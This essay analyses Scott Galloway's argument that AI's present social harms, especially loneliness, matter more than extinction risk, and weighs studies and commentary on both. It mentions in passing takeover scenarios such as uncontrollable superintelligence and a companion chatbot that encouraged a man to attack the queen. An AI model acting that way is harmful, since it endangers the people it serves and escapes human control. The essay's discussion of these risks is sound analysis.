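# Scott Galloway on AI: present social harms before the risk of extinction

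## What does Galloway claim, and how firmly?

Scott Galloway is an American entrepreneur (Fortune, 2026), a professor of marketing at New York University's Stern School of Business and a prominent commentator on the technology industry. He writes the newsletter *No Mercy / No Malice*, hosts *The Prof G Pod* and co-hosts the podcast *Pivot* with the journalist Kara Swisher. His bestselling books include *The Four* and *Post Corona*, according to the notes to his interview with The Diary Of CEO, *AI Wasn’t Built For You. The Rich Don’t Need You Anymore!* (2026). His subject is how technology companies raise money, make money and avoid regulators. His views on those matters deserve more trust than his views on what a future machine could do, because he is not an AI researcher.

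Since 2023 Galloway has held that people worry too much about AI killing everyone and too little about what it is already doing to them. The first worry is called existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes the future out of human control. He contrasts it with near-term harms, which AI causes now or could cause with present technology, such as scams, dependence on chatbots or lost competition.

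Two public appeals put existential risk on the front pages in the spring of 2023. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and hundreds of other people in the industry signed it. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs did not act quickly. They were worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control of civilization. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, signed it, as did the heads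 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is a claim about what deserves attention and gives no probability of extinction. Most of what Galloway has written in reply is also about what deserves attention.

Someone who dismisses warnings about extinction through AI may mean that it is impossible, that it is possible but unlikely, or that it should not be the first priority. People easily shift between these different claims. If extinction were impossible, there would be nothing left to discuss. If it is only unlikely, it may still matter more than a certain but limited harm, because everyone could die, and much of the dispute is about how small a chance can be ignored. A person can also think extinction fairly likely but give it low priority, for instance because nobody knows what to do about it, or because talking about it helps companies avoid responsibility for what they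 are doing this year. So a technical argument about what machines could do might refute the claim of impossibility but leave the claim about priorities largely unaffected.

### Three essays in the spring of 2023

Before the pause letter, Galloway was rather cheerful about AI. In GZERO Media's *Why Scott Galloway is “cautiously optimistic” about AI*, an early 2023 interview, the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked where he stood between panic and elation, and Galloway put himself at about a six or a seven. He expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed and to do a great deal for health care. The danger he discussed was misinformation. He said somebody could ask ChatGPT for twenty vaccine conspiracy theories in the voice of a credible doctor, test them on social media, and put money behind the ones that spread fastest.

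Galloway (2023) discussed the letter in *Guardrails* on April 21, a month after it came out. He lists disasters that people were then predicting, from phishing scams to "rogue AI gods determined to eradicate humanity", and adds that experts agree all of it is possible. His tone is half joking (he calls such predictions "the new bingo"), but if he is taken literally, he accepts on the experts' authority that extinction is possible, before making any argument of his own.

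He then called the pause a bad idea. His main reason, given in a parenthesis, was that China, Russia and North Korea would not join in. This is an argument about feasibility, and someone who thought extinction quite likely could also make it. Many people who do think so have had to answer it. The signatories had asked for a pause that covered all the key actors, and Galloway was predicting that they would not get one. His second reason was that he did not believe Musk would have wanted a pause if Musk had controlled OpenAI.

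Galloway wanted a federal regulator, perhaps a new cabinet-level agency. He pointed to Senator Michael Bennet's bill for a commission on digital platforms, which had stalled since its introduction the year before. He dismissed two federal documents, the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and a risk framework from the standards agency NIST, as "fake regulation" because neither was law. His model was road safety. Sixty years ago, car crashes killed more than 50,000 Americans a year. The country set up the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and by his figures the death rate halved between 1966 and 2021. The comparison suits near-term harms well but extinction badly, because the road agency learned from crashes that had already happened, and nobody would be alive to learn from an extinction.

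The line most naturally quoted against him came three weeks later, on May 12, before the one-sentence statement. Galloway (2023) wrote in *AiLONE* that the people who invented AI had become "full-time catastrophists" as soon as their stock options vested, and were "hyping the wrong catastrophe". He uses "catastrophist" for someone who publicly warns that AI may destroy humanity, often someone who helped to build it. He was "less worried about SkyNet declaring war on the species", or about ending up as a paperclip, than about loneliness, which he called an epidemic more damaging than Covid-19. SkyNet is the military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The paperclip comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips converts everything within reach into them, including people.

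Galloway used the phrases "less worried" and "wrong catastrophe" to rank SkyNet below present social harms, without denying that it is a risk. He gave no odds for it, so readers cannot tell whether he ranked it lower because he thought it improbable, because it was far off, or because loneliness was already killing people. He measured harm by present death, disease and disability. Anything that has not yet happened scores zero on that measure, however probable it is, so the measure is a poor way to compare an epidemic with a future threat.

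His fullest statement of 2023, *Techno-Narcissism*, appeared on June 16, two and a half weeks after the extinction statement. Galloway (2023) wrote that people who promise AI will save the world and people who warn it will end it are performing "two covers of the same song", by which he meant that both are expressing self-importance. He thought that "AI sentience is a stretch" but granted that there are "plausible paths to horrific outcomes", noting that even simple computer viruses had done billions of dollars of damage.

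Galloway's remark about sentience mostly misses the catastrophists' argument. Sentience is the capacity to feel or experience something, and Bostrom's paperclip machine can do its damage without it. The machine needs a goal, great competence, and makers who failed to specify what they really wanted. Galloway was closer to the catastrophists on that last point than he let on. A few paragraphs later he conceded that nobody knows how to get AI systems to do exactly what we want, and that in many cases nobody understands how they do what they do, which is roughly where the technical worry starts.

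Galloway came closest to calling extinction unlikely in a forecast near the end. He wrote that the future would look like neither *Terminator* nor *The Jetsons*, because real outcomes are never the extremes that futurists imagine and usually turn out "more boring than anticipated". This rule of thumb has a good record for gadgets, but it is thin evidence about extinction, since no forecaster would be here to check the record if the worst had happened. It also fits poorly with his own best example. He wrote that nobody has used a nuclear weapon against people in almost 80 years "because we did the work", citing public pressure on governments, a U.S.-Russian arms reduction treaty that cost half a billion dollars a year, and a non-proliferation treaty that all but four countries had signed. If that is right, a bad outcome was a real possibility throughout, and it took deliberate effort to avoid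 it.

The treaties raise a difficulty for the April essay too. In that essay Galloway dismissed a pause because rival states would never agree to it, but by June he was admiring agreements between such rivals on weapons that both sides badly wanted. The two views are compatible, since a treaty with inspectors differs from a voluntary six-month halt, and several of these treaties took decades. But then the objection to a pause is that it was hasty and unenforceable, which is weaker than the objection that the other side "won't".

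Galloway still put social harm first. His "greatest fear" was that AI would turn out to be "social media 2.0", driving people further apart, and he thought the danger came from executives and politicians: "the threat of AI does not come from the AI itself." He ended by asking for better business models and more arrests of executives, and repeated that there was no need for a pause. In April he had wanted to seize the moment and build a new agency, but now he wrote that "we aren't going to wish a regulatory body into existence", and he suspected that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted licenses to keep competitors out.

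In his three essays of 2023, Galloway argues strongly and repeatedly that extinction is the wrong priority. He supports the claim that extinction is unlikely with a rule of thumb and a remark about sentience. Nothing in the essays supports the claim that extinction is impossible, and *Guardrails* contradicts it.

### "Oppenheimer, Inc."

Galloway seems to have kept the same order of concern for some time after that. In December 2025 he interviewed Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who campaigns against manipulative technology. The description of the episode, The Prof G Pod's *The AI Dilemma* (2025), began with children as "the front line of the AI crisis" and only later mentioned the race between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work.

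In September 2026 the warnings returned, louder than before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic. A few days later Altman and Musk said they agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the pace of AI had to slow before it did severe harm, according to James (2026), in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss*. Galloway responded on September 18, the day before he was due on CNN, where he expected Michael Smerconish to ask him what was going on. "The honest answer is I don't know," wrote Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*. He was certain only that a few companies were once again taking the profits and leaving the public with the risks. The title refers to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb.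 Galloway asked whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell bombs to Procter & Gamble.

Galloway was sure of his claims about the AI business but unsure about the technology, which roughly matches his expertise. On the technology he relied on Hinton, who had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics and had divided the risks of AI into two kinds in an interview for the Nobel website. Hinton said that in the short term people will misuse AI for fraud, deepfakes or biological weapons, and that in the longer term AI itself may take over. He thought it equally crazy to say that all will be well or that a takeover is inevitable. Galloway passed this on without disputing the risk of a takeover. His only objection was to the "job apocalypse", the prediction of lasting mass unemployment, which he called "bullshit".

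In a passage that sets this essay apart from his earlier ones, Galloway wrote that humanity must choose how to proceed with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. He called it "a technology we cannot fully comprehend or control" and said we are no longer choosing whether to develop it. He described two options, which are to regulate it in a way that limits the risks and keeps the rewards, or to go full speed ahead despite a widespread belief among researchers that there is a "non-zero chance" of an extinction-level event in the near future.

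This commits Galloway to less than it may seem. "Non-zero" could mean one in a million or one in five, and he reports the researchers' belief without giving odds of his own. But he uses that belief as a reason against going full speed ahead, so he must think it deserves some weight.

The fork also omits the option of a government trying to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Galloway knew of such a proposal, because in the next paragraph he describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a ban, with prison terms of 20 years. He mentions it as a sign of populist anger and does not argue against it. This may be partly because he expects AI to do so much good that he would rather steer the technology than forbid it. He cites a system at the Cleveland Clinic that helped to cut deaths from sepsis there by 41%, and estimates that the same tool across American health care could save more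 than 140,000 lives a year. That is 41% of the 350,000 Americans whom sepsis kills annually, so he assumes that every hospital would do as well as the Cleveland Clinic.

By then he still accepted that extinction was possible, as he had in April 2023, and he had returned to his original position on regulation. He was also still scornful of people who warn about AI. He called founders who discover the danger after becoming billionaires "obnoxious and unhelpful", and said the public story about AI had turned into "a *Terminator* reboot nobody asked for".

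Galloway's view of the technology itself did change. In May 2026 he published *Apocalypse No* (2026), an attack on predictions of mass unemployment. The text on Prof G Media describes AGI in passing as "a technology that may never materialize", and the mood among Silicon Valley insiders who expected it to create a permanent underclass as "a consensual hallucination". If AGI may never arrive, neither may superintelligence, which the extinction scenario requires. By September he was writing as though superintelligence were coming and only the manner of its arrival were uncertain, and he did not mention the difference. The May remark was an aside in an essay about jobs, so it is limited evidence, but this is a change of view and not only of emphasis. His view has also changed since 2023, when he wrote that the threat does not come from the AI itself. That is hard to reconcile with his quoting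 Hinton, without objection, on machines that take over.

Galloway's priorities shift only in emphasis. He now counts extinction as one more reason for the regulation he has wanted, on other grounds, since the month after the pause letter. He does not withdraw his 2023 ranking or put extinction above loneliness.

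## Are extinction warnings self-serving, and do they distract from present harm?

Galloway distrusts people who warn of AI catastrophe because of what he thinks they gain from it. He made this argument most fully in his June 2023 essay *Techno-Narcissism*, where he noted that many of the loudest had built the technology themselves. He thought the warnings won them attention, protected them from competitors and gave them an excuse.

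Attention is the simplest of these motives. Galloway wrote that the best way for a "semifamous computer engineer" to become more famous is to tell every reporter he can that he has invented something that could destroy the world. Galloway expects reporters to print the claim because he thinks the media's real bias is toward spectacle.

The charge about competitors concerns Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told Congress in May 2023 that the country needed a new federal agency to scrutinize AI models. He offered to help define which companies and products should get licenses. Galloway took "get licenses" to mean "compete with OpenAI". Getting a license takes money and time that a company with billions of dollars can spare but a start-up often cannot. If the large company also helps to write the criteria, it can fit them to what it already does. Economists call it regulatory capture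 when rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Galloway quoted the antitrust scholar Tim Wu, a former White House adviser: "Licensing regimes are the death of competition in most places they operate." Fear of extinction strengthens the case for licenses, since few people would demand them for a product that caused only minor problems.

Extinction warnings can serve as an excuse, because if disaster is an inevitable result of progress, nobody in particular caused it. Galloway imagined Dr. Frankenstein announcing early on that his monster was unstable and unstoppable, so that when it began throwing children into lakes he could say he had told everyone so. He thought social media companies had similarly used technical complexity for years to hide their part in teenage depression. But a warning can also work against the person who gives it, because a manufacturer who publicly says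 a product may kill people and then sells it will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have known.

By May 2026 Galloway was also arguing that AI chiefs talk of catastrophe to justify huge valuations and raise cheap capital, according to *Scott Galloway and Steven Bartlett* (2026), a blogger's summary of his interview with The Diary Of A CEO. He makes the same charge about predictions of mass unemployment.

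### Who gains from a warning?

An extinction warning can serve the interests of the person giving it and still be true, just as a locksmith who wants to sell a new lock may be right that the old one is weak. That interest is a reason to get a second opinion, preferably from someone who doesn't stand to gain from the warning. Galloway did not look for a second opinion in his essay.

Extinction warnings have also come from people outside the AI companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to criticize the company freely. They also point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the one-sentence statement on extinction alongside the executives, and that many of these signatories had no comparable stake in AI companies. Nick Bostrom published his book on superintelligence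 in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released.

The most recent case is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and his resignation post drew more than 70 million views, PBS News Hour reported. Leaving rules out salary as a motive, but not fame. His post matters more as testimony about his former colleagues, from someone who no longer had a product to sell. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. He cannot speak for all of them, and their fears could be sincere but wrong.

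Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be honest and still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and a technology powerful enough to end civilization can presumably also do routine office work. This is a better argument than Galloway's because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. But it is a weaker objection to the warnings, because if true and false warnings both sell, we can't tell whether a warning is true from the fact that it sells.

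It isn't clear that extinction warnings help sell AI. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk caused the growth. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so by Galloway's standard their claims need checking too. A news report that Galloway linked to in September 2026 described warnings about AI pushing down Nasdaq futures. In July, he had blamed AI's damaged reputation partly on poor messaging by executives, according to the summary of The Prof G Pod's *Fixing AI's Branding Problem + Advice for Anxious Public Speakers* (2026). Perhaps the same message excites investors and frightens everyone else, but then it would be more than a clever sales tactic, because it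 would also damage AI's reputation.

Galloway retorted in September that AI founders had become concerned about the peril they created only "after vesting their way to billionaire status". He compared them to a Frankenstein who begs for help with his monster while making new ones. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, because anyone who keeps building a product they think may kill everyone owes the public a good explanation. The usual explanation is that somebody less careful would build it instead, but a less careful developer would give the same explanation. The retort also applies only to founders, not to Coxon, Hinton, Bostrom or the academics who signed the statement, and it leaves open whether the peril is real. Galloway seems to accept this in practice, because he relies on Hinton for his account of the danger in the same essay.

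The labs' own calls for a slowdown also make it harder to tell whether the warnings are self-serving. Altman and Musk backed Dario Amodei's call within days of Coxon's resignation (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Companies that cared only about sales would be unlikely to ask for a slowdown unless it also bound their rivals and kept the current leaders ahead. Just before Amodei's call, *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) argued that the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how society governs it.

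That is a reasonable worry, but the motive argument can explain opposite behavior. If a company races ahead, critics can call it greedy, and if it asks to slow down, they can say it wants to lock out competitors. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone decide which warnings to believe. The terms companies accept would be more informative, for instance whether they would submit to rules that outsiders wrote and that burden the leaders more than the followers.

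Galloway has commercial interests in AI himself. He disclosed in the 2023 essay that his company was building an AI version of him, and below his sign-off he advertised a workshop on business strategy for generative AI. He would rightly object if a reader dismissed his views on loneliness because of these interests.

### Can he want a regulator and oppose licenses?

Two months before he attacked Altman's proposal, Galloway had called for a federal regulator. The two positions are compatible if a regulator can work without issuing permits. His model was the road safety agency, which sets standards and orders recalls but does not approve each new car before it goes on sale. A start-up can therefore enter the car market without first getting permission.

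He has also long wanted government to open the industry to more competition. In Tech.eu's *'It's frightening how concentrated this industry is'* (2024), he discussed breaking up the big AI companies. Licensing would have roughly the opposite effect on competition. In CNN's *The economics of AI outweigh ethics for tech CEOs, business leader says* (February 2026), he complained that government was failing to provide "thoughtful, sensible regulations", a phrase that doesn't specify what the rules should be.

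The design of a regulator matters because other people object to having one at all. When Amodei argued for regulation in August 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that an agency would be "a DMV for AI" that created long queues and hobbled American companies, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The DMV is the office where Americans wait for a driver's license. His complaint is fair if the agency must approve every model before release, but much weaker if it investigates accidents.

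But Galloway also compares AI to nuclear weapons, imagining Robert Oppenheimer selling bombs to Procter & Gamble, and governments don't regulate nuclear weapons through recalls. The non-proliferation treaty he admired in 2023 recognizes five nuclear powers and asks all other countries to forgo the weapons. That is a licensing regime with a closed list of incumbents, and he praised it because competition in atomic bombs is bad. Wu's remark is a strong argument against licenses if AI is like cars, but if AI is like nuclear weapons, the loss of competition may be acceptable. Galloway therefore can't settle which regulator he wants without taking a view on the extinction risk, which he would rather rank lower.

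### The interview with Tristan Harris

Galloway is much gentler with a catastrophist he trusts. His conversation with Tristan Harris, the former Google design ethicist, came out on The Prof G Pod on December 11, 2025. Twelve days later it ran in the feed of his other podcast, with an introduction by his co-host Kara Swisher, as Pivot's *The AI Dilemma with Tristan Harris* (2025). (That version carried an advertisement for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.)

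Harris argued that artificial general intelligence would be more fundamental than fire or electricity, because intelligence produced both. Galloway said he looked at such things "almost too much" through the lens of markets, and that AI companies seemed overvalued to him, though the technology was a real breakthrough. He asked whether Harris saw AI as more of an existential threat than an opportunity. Harris stressed how far AI had already exceeded expectations, and mentioned hacking and new biological weapons. Galloway did not dispute any of this, but said he wanted "to focus on a narrow part of it" and changed the subject to a present harm, chatbots that play characters for young users. He also puts present harms first in print.

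Harris doesn't rank the dangers that way. He named four outcomes that everyone should refuse: mass job losses without a plan for the workers, AI surveillance that ends privacy, companions that exploit human attachment, and superintelligent systems that nobody can control. He thinks the same race drives them all. He claimed, for example, that companies want children's conversations with chatbots partly as training data for more powerful systems. If he is right, a law that protected those children would also slightly hinder the development of the systems he fears most.

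Galloway pushed back hardest on treaties. Harris had pointed out that nine countries have nuclear weapons rather than 150, because governments built a system to stop them spreading. Galloway liked the thought but wondered if the comparison was dated, although he had used it himself in 2023. "It's really hard to monitor advances in AI," he said, and he feared that small states or terrorist groups would carry on while the large economies paused. Harris replied that advanced chips are to AI what uranium was to nuclear weapons. A rogue group could run a small model, but only big organizations can train the most dangerous ones. He cited *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, for the view that an agreement would require tracking about 95% of the world's computing power. Harris mentioned companies working on monitoring equipment for data centers, but he did not show that governments could meet such a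 demanding condition.

Galloway never suggested that Harris was exaggerating for gain. Harris said he had lived on a nonprofit salary for ten years and had no book to sell, and Galloway thanked him for being a "steadfast voice". Galloway's argument about motives therefore seems to be a complaint about executives, though he sometimes words it as if it applied to everyone who warns of extinction.

### Do the warnings crowd out other worries?

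Even an honest warning about extinction could do damage if it drew attention away from other problems. Galloway wrote in 2023 that visions of AI eliminating humanity were "taking up all the oxygen", and that this suited companies whose existing products were making mistakes in policing, hiring and medicine. Researchers can test the claim that warnings distract, unlike the claim about motives, by checking whether people who hear more about extinction care less about present harms.

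In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. They assigned some participants to read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

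In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about anything else. In the first experiment, readers of these headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, though this effect faded in the third. One result in the second experiment favored Galloway's view. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

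Reading about extinction does not seem to make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least right after five headlines. But participants could rate both worries nine out of ten, while legislatures have limited time, newspapers have limited front-page space, and foundations have limited money for research. The experiments did not measure how institutions divide these resources, which is what most critics have in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize chatbots, draws the same distinction, contrasting the Zurich result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

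A newer study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), suggests that extinction warnings do not hold the public's attention well. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also argue that campaigns centered on extinction have not mobilized people for long. If the warnings fade so quickly, they are a weak distraction from present harm, but a campaigner who wants AI regulated for any reason might do better to talk about Galloway's subjects than about extinction. Politics in 2026 offers some support for that. Galloway noted in September that voters in seven states would decide on at least 16 local ballot measures about data centers that year, so extinction had not taken up all the public's attention.

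Two other commentators took up the complaint that autumn. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but that he had a thousand other worries about things already on their way, beginning with jobs. This is close to Galloway's position, though Mollick puts it more calmly. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, goes further than both. McNamee (2026), in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, argues that the industry talked about existential risk to make AI seem inevitable and to escape blame, which is also Galloway's Frankenstein argument. McNamee thinks the serious danger is a financial bubble. Galloway also suspects the industry's motives but has not called the risk itself hype.

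The philosopher Huw Price asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now can make other existential risks worse. A country that can't agree on basic facts, for example, would probably handle any emergency badly. Someone with a limited budget has to choose between the two kinds of risk only when no single measure helps with both.

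### Eighty million expected deaths

People who put extinction first often argue from expected deaths, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to about 80 million expected deaths. They use this figure to compare a small chance of an enormous loss with a smaller loss that is certain. It is not a forecast of 80 million deaths, because extinction would kill everyone if it happened.

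If loneliness contributed to a million deaths a year worldwide, a round number chosen for the arithmetic and not an estimate, it would take 80 years to equal the expected deaths from the 1% chance of extinction. But Galloway's complaint is about AI, and AI cannot have caused most of the loneliness, because he was already calling it an epidemic in May 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old. If AI were responsible for one in twenty of these deaths, also an invented figure, its toll would be 50,000 a year.

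| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Years of AI-related loneliness deaths needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 8,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 16 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 2 months |

The result depends almost entirely on the probability in the first column, which nobody can measure. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence. The responses are educated guesses about something that has never happened. Galloway's own "non-zero chance" is consistent with every row of the table, and someone who puts the probability at one in a million can accept the multiplication and still side with him.

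The number of deaths a policy could prevent also matters more than the total. If a treaty cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it would save 8 million expected lives, far more than any rule about chatbots could. If the best available policy lowered the chance by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 expected lives. A law that prevented a fifth of the AI-related loneliness deaths would save 10,000 lives in its first year, and officials could measure whether it was working.

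## What does he fear for lonely and young people?

Galloway's argument about loneliness starts with the convenience of AI assistants. In *AiLONE*, his May 2023 essay accusing AI's inventors of hyping the wrong catastrophe, he predicted that AI would give anyone with an iPhone the kind of help he already pays for, from tutors and accountants to dog walkers. He thought this was mostly good news, but he believes people learn to deal with each other through the small difficulties that an assistant removes.

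Galloway called AI assistants "the ultimate helicopter parent". He argues that they spare users the trouble of asking, waiting and hearing no. AI companions, which are chatbots that serve as a friend, partner or confidant, remove the risk of rejection altogether. People who seldom face rejection get little practice at coping with it, so they take fewer chances with strangers and spend less time with other people. In his view, this isolation damages their health. He added in 2024 that it also makes them easier to draw into extremism.

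His evidence that rejection is good practice is his own life. He lost four school elections, asked four girls to the prom without success, and pitched investors for most of a decade before raising any money. He says this taught him that the downside of asking is small, so he approached a stranger at the pool of the Raleigh Hotel. Their oldest son's middle name is Raleigh. But his risks paid off, and someone who gives up after asking out four people and being rejected by all of them has had the same practice. The argument also applies much better to AI companions than to assistants, since it is hard to see how software that rebooks a flight would make anyone lonely.

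Much of Galloway's fear comes from his case against social media. Facebook's founders promised to connect people, and he thinks they did the opposite, so he calls the industry "asocial" media. He cites studies in which people who cut down on social media often felt better about themselves and closer to others. He expects AI to repeat the pattern, with "less talking, less touching, less mating", as he put it a month later. But he also writes that loneliness among young Americans has been rising since 1976, 28 years before Facebook existed. Social media may therefore have sped up the rise, but it cannot have started it.

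He calls this dehumanization an externality, economists' term for harm a business does to people outside the sale, such as a factory's neighbors. Loneliness only partly fits the term, because the lonely person is usually the customer. A government can stop a factory from poisoning its neighbors without judging what anyone buys, but it can protect an adult from his own chatbot only by overruling his choice. Galloway's firmest demand concerns children, who are an easier case.

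### Is loneliness worse than Covid-19?

Galloway writes that social isolation goes with a 29% higher risk of heart disease and a 32% higher risk of stroke, and concludes that "loneliness kills". The figures match those in *Loneliness and social isolation as risk factors for coronary heart disease and stroke* (Valtorta et al., 2016), which pooled studies that followed people over time. The plausible range for heart disease was wide, from 4% to 59%. The studies were also observational, so some of the 29% may have nothing to do with isolation. Illness can keep someone at home, and poverty can lead to both isolation and heart disease. Researchers try to adjust for such factors but may not remove their effects completely.

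Isolation, which means having few contacts, is also different from loneliness, the painful feeling of having too few. Galloway treats them as the same thing. A chatbot could relieve loneliness while leaving a person just as isolated, or even more so.

He went further in his March 2024 essay *Mammal.ai*, writing that isolation raises the risk of premature death by 29%, "more than smoking 15 cigarettes per day". That comparison can't be right, because in large studies smokers die at two to three times the rate of people who never smoked, an increase of at least 100%.

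Whether loneliness causes more "death, disease, and disability" than Covid-19, as he claims, depends on the year. Suppose a quarter of Americans are isolated and isolation raises their death rate by 29%. Isolation would then raise total deaths by about 7% (0.25 × 0.29), accounting for roughly 200,000 of the 3 million American deaths each year. Covid killed more than 400,000 Americans in 2021 and about 50,000 in 2023. On these assumptions, he was wrong about the pandemic at its height but right about the year he was writing. The assumptions are generous, though. The World Health Organization's 2025 estimate of about 871,000 loneliness deaths a year worldwide would mean fewer than 40,000 in the United States if they were spread evenly by population.

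### Soldiers with AI girlfriends

In November 2024 Galloway said the biggest threat to the United States would be domestic terrorism by "men and women in uniform who are weaponized by AI girlfriends", according to Rodriguez Martinez, Goodwin and Carnevali, in *AI will create new jobs but fuel US domestic terrorism*. He was describing an enemy recruiting isolated young men, rather than those men turning violent by themselves, as people sometimes assume.

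In *Mammal.ai*, Galloway describes how a spy agency or terrorist group could use public records to find thousands of people in sensitive jobs and approach them with AI girlfriends or boyfriends. The software would learn when each target is tired, angry or paranoid. At the right moment, it would ask for a password or ask the target not to inspect a certain container. Galloway, who teaches marketing, compares this to a sales funnel that ends in an act of terror instead of the sale of a box of coffee pods. He thinks it could radicalize hundreds of people, maybe thousands. Everyone is somewhat vulnerable, but he calls young men "ground zero" because so many of them lack friends and male role models.

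In the same essay, he considers it "cinematic" to worry about AI attacking humans, and thinks humans are more likely to use AI to attack each other.

His examples support parts of the plot. Jack Teixeira, a National Guardsman, leaked military secrets to impress friends online. The Fort Hood shooter of 2009 was an isolated man who needed little encouragement by email from a radical cleric. In the closest case, a man encouraged by his companion on the app Replika broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the queen. So lonely people can be recruited with little effort, and a chatbot can encourage someone to attempt violence. But none of his examples involves a state or terrorist group using an AI companion to recruit someone, and he gives no reason to rank this above every other threat to the country.

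Galloway wants after-school groups, athletic leagues, national service, vocational training and more money for the young. He also wants older men to befriend boys who are not their sons. These remedies have little to do with software, and they might be worth having even if no enemy ever builds AI girlfriends.

### The chatbot that lasted six hours

The AI version of Galloway released to the public seems to have been a different project from the one his company was building in June 2023. In *Love Algorithmically*, Galloway (2025) says he receives 20 to 30 thoughtful emails a day asking for advice and can answer only a fraction of them. A former graduate instructor of his, by then at Google, offered a solution. Neither Galloway nor Google paid the other for the resulting project, which Google announced as a "decision mentor" that drew on more than 1,200 of his books, podcasts, posts and videos.

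Galloway shut it down after six hours. Between planning it and launching it, he had read reports of young men who killed themselves after forming intense relationships with companion apps. He says the turning point was an interview by Kara Swisher, his *Pivot* co-host, with the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. They had found months of conversations in which their son told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. Galloway's worst fear was that a young man would harm himself after seeking companionship from an AI version of a real person, including him.

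He concludes from this that "no one under 18 should get access to an AI companion." He points out that the country already sets age limits for pornography, alcohol and the military.

But his own avatar already had safeguards of this kind. Its makers had designed it to avoid mental health advice and keep out children under 18, and it sent users who mentioned self-harm to crisis hotlines. He closed it anyway, which suggests that he doubted whether such safeguards were enough, although a person may reasonably hold himself to a stricter standard than the law should impose on others. Some of the young men he worried about were also adults, whom an age limit would not protect.

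### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

The best-known experiments on AI companions contradict Galloway's view, at least over short periods. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. Much of the benefit seemed to come from feeling heard. But Galloway predicts that people will gradually stop making the effort with friends, and a week is too short to show that harm.

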